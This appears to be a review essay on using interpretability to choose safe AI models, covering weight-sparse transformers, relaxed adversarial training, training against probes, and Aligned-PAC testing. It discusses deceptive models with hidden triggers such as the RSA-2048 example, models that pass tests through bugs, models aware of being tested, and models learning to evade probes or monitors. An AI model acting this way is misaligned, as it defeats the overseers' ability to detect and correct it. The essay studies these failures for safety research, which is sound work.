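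So scale alone does not seem to rule out a model organized around concepts, but the remainder may give the model another way to bypass them. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training the model's activity to match concept labels could make it look readable even if those concepts do not drive its decisions. To test this, someone would have to change individual concepts and check whether the model's behaviour changes as their labels imply, including on tasks where other information would be useful.

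### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make networks readable without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

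They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of internal parts that could still do the task when every other part was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the models depended on these circuits.

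The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

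Another circuit shows that reading a model can reveal a shortcut before anyone has seen it fail. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another. The circuit estimated how deeply the lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a very long list would dilute this average and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes made the model choose the wrong number of brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so the weakness found by reading this model was not unique to it.

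Sparse models are more readable, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the network wider improved both performance and readability, because there were more possible connections to select during training. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

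Other recent work has made sparse models easier to examine but has not removed that limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

A sparse model could also help people understand a more capable one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with *bridges* that translate between their internal activity. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, to save computation. These experiments are preliminary, and the sparse model could fail to show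 whatever the translation leaves out.

A model with few connections is not necessarily readable. Christiano worried that a Boolean circuit could contain encrypted reasoning even though each gate has only two inputs. In the sparse transformers, concepts involved in harder tasks were often still spread over several nodes that also did other work. The team chose three circuits to study because they seemed simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. The results show that sparsity makes some ordinary computations easier to read, but they do not test whether it would expose a model under pressure to hide something.

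### Programs as models

Computer programs are the most familiar readable models. Researchers have used them as *world models*, which predict the result of each possible action. *Agent2World* (2025) defines the task as turning a written description of an environment into a program that specifies the possible states, the available actions and the result of each action. A planning algorithm can then run the program to compare actions before taking any.

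Language models have made such programs much easier to produce. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system that turns the written rules of a game into Python code for planning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) covers another method, in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and a search keeps the versions that best explain recorded events. People can inspect and test these programs, but each environment needs its own, and writing and revising it can take a lot of computation.

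Programs can be competitive where short rules govern the environment, as in many games. Even there, requiring a neat structure can make them less accurate. *OPINE-World* (2026) wrote programs to model the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. Among several program layouts given the same observations, the most accurate let the code for related objects interact. A layout organized by object type used more text but predicted less accurately. Some events in these games involve several objects at once, so they are hard to split into a separate rule for each object.

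A general language such as Python excludes no computable model. A program could contain a trained neural network as a long list of numbers, or use "exec" to run code hidden in text, as in Xu's example. A smaller language can exclude such programs. *Finite Automata Extraction* (2025) uses a special-purpose language to build models of games from video. But if that language can't express one of the game's rules, the intended model is missing from the space, just as it is when a designer builds in the wrong symmetry.

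Readable names can also mislead. A function called "is_husky" might check for snow, like the wrongly labelled detector in Barnes's example. This is easier to discover in a program, because a reader can run that function separately on a picture of a husky on grass. But nobody knows how to write a short program that recognizes dogs from raw pixels. A practical program would probably pass the picture to a neural network, and people can't read the network to tell whether it detects the husky or the snow.

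## When can a strong search criterion be used on a transparent model?

A search criterion is strong when it rejects nearly every candidate or when training pushes hard to improve a model's score. If a strong criterion measures only behaviour, it favours the models that score best, including those that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that optimizes code and produces a version that passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an untested input. More capable models can exploit subtler gaps in the tests. Even very strong selection on behaviour cannot distinguish an intended model from a malign one that gives the same answers.

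More tests do not always help. *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out that AI systems have to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but nobody can safely test for this directly, because a realistic test would have to give the system a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

If people can read a model's workings, they can include them in the criterion. The search could then look for the lowest value of

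score = training loss + c × (judged probability that the workings are bad)

where c sets how much the judgement counts. A husky classifier that relied on snow would then score worse than one that relied on ears and coat, even if both labelled every training picture correctly.

### Failures that nobody can stage

Hubinger developed an early version of this idea, with guidance from Christiano, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He wanted a model that never behaves "unacceptably". A model can make honest mistakes or fail to do anything useful and still be acceptable, so the requirement should not make a hard task much harder.

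Testing alone gives a weak guarantee. Suppose a model has some fixed chance of behaving unacceptably at each step, and we start with no idea what that chance is (a uniform prior). If it behaves well for t steps in training, the probability that it fails at least once in the next d steps is d / (t + d + 1). After a million clean steps, that is about 0.1% for the next thousand steps and about 50% for the next million. Even this guarantee assumes that nothing distinguishes training from use, so it does not cover a deceptive model that can tell them apart.

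In ordinary adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training penalizes the misbehaviour. But a deceptive model could misbehave only on an input that the adversary cannot produce. Hubinger uses Christiano's example of the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had factored. The adversary would have to factor the number to build the input, whereas the model only has to recognize the factors if someone publishes them after training.

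Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation without producing it, for instance "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates two probabilities for each description α, and training penalizes the model by

the highest value, over all α, of P(α occurs in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably | α occurs)

If there is a 10% chance that the factors appear and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is at least 0.09, although nobody has seen the model misbehave. The overseer can't estimate the 90% from trials and has to get it by reading the model.

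Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default. The adversary only has to describe a plausible failure that the readable parts of the model do not rule out, so an opaque model gets a high penalty. The search therefore has to find a model transparent enough for the overseer to rule out such failures. Hubinger considers the existence of a "highly-transparent, competitive model" the scheme's most critical condition.

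The overseer is the model itself, with help from people or from further copies, so a bad model might approve its own faults. To prevent this, developers can make the overseer an earlier copy that people already trust, and inspect the model often enough that it cannot learn to deceive that copy between inspections. If an inspection reveals a problem, they can find where it began by repeatedly halving the range of saved copies, which takes ten inspections for 1,024 copies, and then retrain from just before that point.

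### When half the approved models are bad

Even a quite accurate check of a model's workings can let through many unintended models. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the models that do well in training is intended, and that 95% of intended models and 1% of the others pass the check. Among 10,000 models that do well in training, 95 of the 100 intended models and 99 of the 9,900 others would pass, so only about 49% of the models that pass would be intended. For that share to reach 99%, only about 1 in 10,000 of the unintended models could pass.

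A search that optimizes for passing makes this worse. Suppose the search alters and resubmits each rejected model, for up to ten attempts in total. Suppose also that each attempt has the same chance of passing as before, and that the alterations never turn an unintended model into an intended one. Nearly all the intended models now pass, but so do 9.6% of the others, or about 947 models. The intended share of approved models falls to just under 10%.

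The last assumption is pessimistic, because pressure to pass could also improve a model's workings. Whether a strong criterion does more good than harm depends on these five conditions:

1. The reading covers everything in the model that matters.
2. The model space contains a solution that is both readable and competitive.
3. The reading stays accurate under the pressure of the search.
4. The judge can tell good workings from bad.
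5. The chosen model also succeeds on requirements kept out of training.

### How much of a large model can people read?

Nobody can yet fully interpret a large language model, and two of the leading teams have stopped making that their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly solves safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards research that could help within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools on its deployed models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

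One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge has to rely more on reading a model's internal activity when the model writes out less of its reasoning.

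*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate that activity. One language model turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a written description, and another turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team supported such findings with independent methods.

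This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, though they became more informative as training continued. A description could also omit a small but important detail and still allow a close reconstruction. This is a serious gap for a search criterion, because the detail that distinguishes a malign model from an intended one may make up very little of the model's activity.

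Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He blames faults in the network's architecture and weak tools for an earlier finding that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were interpretable. Researchers had concluded from that finding that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He believes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

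If he is right, the second condition looks much easier to meet than the inefficient sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues suggest. Developers would not need a special model space, because competitive models would already be readable at the level of neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarizes related evidence that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether such results hold for their unpublished architectures, and recalls that researchers wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. An average loss is weak evidence about those situations, because the 2.9% increase could include errors on the rare decisions that a safety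 check is meant to cover.

Understanding most of a model's neurons is also far from enough to know what the model is trying to achieve. Hubinger suggested giving a model separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its planning procedure and its objective, so that people have less to judge. The overseer would check that the objective is aligned, that the other two parts do not favour any particular aims, and that each part does only its own job, since a second objective could be hidden in the planner. Another option, similar to the later Scientist AI, is to train a model that has knowledge but no planner or objective. Nobody knows whether models with either structure would be competitive.

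Readings of a network can be wrong even when no search is optimizing against them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. Similarly, several popular methods for reading networks can give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing.

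Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a search criterion, one simple test would be to run the same check on random networks and on models with known faults to estimate its false-pass rate. In the worked example, about half of the approved models are intended if that rate is 1%, and nearly all are if it is 0.01%.

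Some errors come from details of the tool. The Jacobian lens, a recent method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, averages over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. An improved version groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so a model that passed a check with the older lens might fail with the newer one.

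### Should training use the reading at all?

Training a model to look good under a reading of its workings can make the reading less reliable, because the model may learn to change what the reading picks up while keeping the unwanted behaviour. In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later called such training "the most forbidden technique". In his view, developers should train only on a model's final output and use readings of its workings only to detect misbehaviour.

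The dispute became practical in 2026, when Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. In its illustration, a model ordinarily trained on correct mathematics written in pirate style learns both the mathematics and the style. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into features people can label, to estimate how strongly training on the example affects each feature. A person, or a language model following written principles, could then keep the mathematics and discard the pirate style.

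Deleting the pirate part of each update eventually fails, because training on the examples still favors that style and the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that do not "fight" gradient descent. Its inspirations included concept ablation, preventative steering, gradient routing and patterning.

Its main evidence comes from work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detects likely hallucinations, and reinforcement learning then gives them a lower reward. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the new answers, so the model in training can affect the activity the probe reads only by changing its answers. According to Goodfire, this method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens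 of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activity.

Critics doubted that choosing which lessons to keep would avoid the basic problem. The method depends on correct labels for the features, and training pressure could shift to parts of the network that nobody has labelled or fully understood. The result on hallucinations does not settle this, because a model can often avoid a hallucination by admitting that it doesn't know, so the intended behaviour was probably fairly easy to learn. The probe might work less well where honest behaviour reduces reward more.

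In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended studying these methods but did not endorse using them on the most advanced models. All training optimizes an imperfect measure of what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason that internal measures must be worse than behavioural ones. Some things may also be much easier to specify internally, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching.

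Nanda argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route. If a model can do well on its task only by defeating the reading, the reading has to be extremely robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, defeating the reading only has to be harder than behaving as intended. In the worked example, suppose each alteration to an unintended model has a 3% chance of making it intended, in which case it passes, and a 1% chance of letting it pass while it is still unintended. Three quarters of the newly approved models would then be intended. If the two chances were reversed, only one quarter would be.

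How developers use the probe may also matter. Nanda worries most about retraining the probe regularly during training. A model that has learned to evade one fixed probe may still be readable with a new one, whereas repeated retraining puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe in general. One commenter doubted this, asking why a model that had evaded one simple probe should be any more likely to evade the next. Nanda was less worried about reinforcement learning, where the probe affects the reward but training does not follow gradients through it. One respondent disagreed and predicted that the model would learn to evade a wider range of probes. Nanda wants experiments to settle such questions.

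The most important reply was about keeping some evidence that training has not touched. If developers train on behaviour, they can still look at the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that, they can still look at its internal activity. If they train on internal activity and the signs of bad behaviour disappear, they may have no way to tell whether the behaviour disappeared too. The same commenter expected companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proved that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that different tools may fail independently, that interpretability has not yet been shown to work as a final test anyway, and that he does not trust any existing lie detector for language models.

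Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while the final test can use slower, more thorough ones. In the worked example, if a second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, 98.9% of the models that pass both are intended. If every bad model that passes the first check also passes the second, the share stays near 49%. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent their errors can be.

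Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about using these methods straightforwardly on language models. He defends the methods for a different design, based on his view of the human brain. People can feel bad just because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn that belief into a reward signal, much as a probe would.

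In Byrnes's account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs to improve predictions and desires in response to reward. The reward is based on a reading of beliefs but directly changes only desires, so training puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to look different. A language model has no such division, so the same gradient that changes its aims can also change the activity that a probe measures.

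In a later correction, Byrnes noted that if the system already has a deceptive plan that avoids triggering the probe, and happens to try it, the reward will make it more likely to try it again. The separation would stop training from directly creating such a plan, but not from reinforcing an existing one. He thinks the approach is worth studying but may not be workable. One commenter suggested using gradient routing to imitate the separation in a neural network, so that rewards based on readings change only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a competitive model would have such parameters.

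The amount of selection pressure also matters. Choosing once among eight finished models applies at most three bits of selection, since 2^3 = 8. Using the same reading in every update of a long training run gives training far more opportunities to adapt the model to it. With today's tools, choosing once is much easier to defend, although the figure of 49% shows that even a single filter can let through many bad models.

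### Can the judge tell good workings from bad?

An accurate reading of a model is useful only if someone can draw the right conclusion from it. *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025) argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person using it, and well communicated, and that research has concentrated on faithfulness. A capable model may rely on concepts that people lack, so the paper proposes using the model's representations to teach people those concepts before or during the explanation.

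Hubinger's hard cases show that even familiar concepts can be difficult to judge. Suppose the overseer finds that a model contains an accurate account of what people consider acceptable. An intended model would use it to behave well, but a malign model could use the same component to predict when the overseer will fail to notice misbehaviour, so the overseer has to find out how the rest of the model uses it. Hubinger expects the model's training history to help, because it may show what the component developed to do.

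A model may also be harmless only because its reasoning is incomplete. Hubinger describes a model that isn't deceptive now but would become deceptive if it reasoned for longer or learned more about its situation. A judge who reads only the model's current plans would approve it. To reject it, the judge has to predict what it would conclude in other circumstances.

People sometimes manage this with small circuits. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted from a circuit that long lists would cause it to make mistakes. A judge will need help with a whole language model, as would the people who rated a library-sized background text in Christiano's scheme. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organization Transluce for an AI assistant that answers questions about another model, such as whether that model has an objective it wouldn't disclose.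 The assistant would turn the question into a criterion that people can test, then produce data that meet it.

The assistant would first learn from a large collection of experiments on the model it is studying. It would then train by reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, and finally be fine-tuned to answer questions in ordinary language. Steinhardt wants people to have good reason to trust its answers, so it has to supply data as well as a verdict. But the assistant is itself a trained model, and it has to generalize from questions with known answers to questions about hidden objectives, much like the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted for the diamond vault.

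### Testing on requirements the training never used

If the reading or the judge is wrong, a model may meet the training criterion well but do badly at what people meant. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose measuring such gaps with a method they call Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for learning guarantees. In their method, people express what they want as a large collection of separate requirements, train the model on some of them, and test whether its success extends to others.

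Each requirement has its own measure of loss, source of examples and highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive roughly as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. If imitation were the only requirement, a car that reacts worse to rare hazards than another could still have the lower average loss by predicting human driving on wide roads slightly better, because hazards make up so little of the data. With separate limits, better imitation can't make up for a failure to avoid collisions.

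For a requirement whose limit is τ, a model with an average loss of r has a shortfall of

max(0, r − τ)²

The *misalignment gap* is a model's average shortfall over all the requirements that people might have drawn, minus its average shortfall over the training requirements. A large gap means that training performance overstates how well the model meets the full range of requirements. A small gap is good only if the training shortfall is also small, because a model that fails every requirement equally has no gap.

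The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements at random, test the model on k new examples of each, and average the shortfalls. The tester then does the same with N random draws from the training requirements, again with new examples, and subtracts. To be within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that gives 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each, or 35,060 examples. The draws from the training requirements need another 35,060.

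The proof accounts for two sources of error. Drawing only 3,506 requirements can put each average off by up to 0.025, by Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the Occam bound. Using only k = 10 examples per requirement raises each estimated average by at most 1/(4k), which is also 0.025, because squaring turns random noise into apparent shortfall. Each average can therefore be off by up to 0.05, and the two together by up to 0.1.

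An error of 0.1 is rather large because all losses and limits lie between 0 and 1. An average shortfall of 0.1 could mean that the model fails a tenth of the requirements as badly as possible. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements with 100 examples each. A more elaborate estimator, which tests many requirements roughly and only a few thoroughly, needs far fewer examples when the permitted error is small. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove that any estimator of the gap needs a number of requirements that grows in proportion to 1/ε² in the worst case.

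A pass-or-fail test needs far less data. Suppose a model's true loss exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of all requirements. If the tester draws 60 requirements, measures the loss on 35 examples of each, and accepts the model only if all 60 measured losses are within their limits, the model has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. However, a good model may fail by chance if its true loss is close to a limit.

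This 5% is the chance that a bad model passes, which differs from the chance that a passing model is bad. If 1 candidate in 100 meets the standard and always passes, and the others pass 5% of the time, only about 17% of the candidates that pass meet the standard.

These guarantees assume that the tester draws the requirements independently from one fixed distribution, uses new examples, and fixes the model before the test. If developers use the results to improve or choose the model, they need new requirements for the next test or an analysis that accounts for the selection. For a fixed list of candidates, the number of extra requirements can be modest. Testing 1,000 candidates on the same requirements, while keeping the chance of accepting any bad one below 5%, requires 199 requirements instead of the 60 needed for a single candidate. This calculation does not apply to a training run that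 keeps adapting to the results, because its candidates are not fixed in advance.

The larger assumption is that the distribution represents what people want. A million nearly identical requirements could leave out something important, and the test would not reveal it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and look for missing ones, but the agent might share blind spots with the model under test. They leave open how many training requirements a model needs before its success extends to new ones. Their theorems show how to detect a failure to generalize but do not guarantee that training will avoid it.

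A deceptive model that recognized every test could satisfy any number of requirements about behaviour. The theorem would still hold, but it would apply only to the model's behaviour in tests. The loss can depend on the model as well as on the example, so a requirement could also concern the model's workings, such as that a husky detector responds to the dog and not to the snow. Testers could keep some of these requirements, and the tools for checking them, out of training, though the estimate would then be only as trustworthy as those tools.
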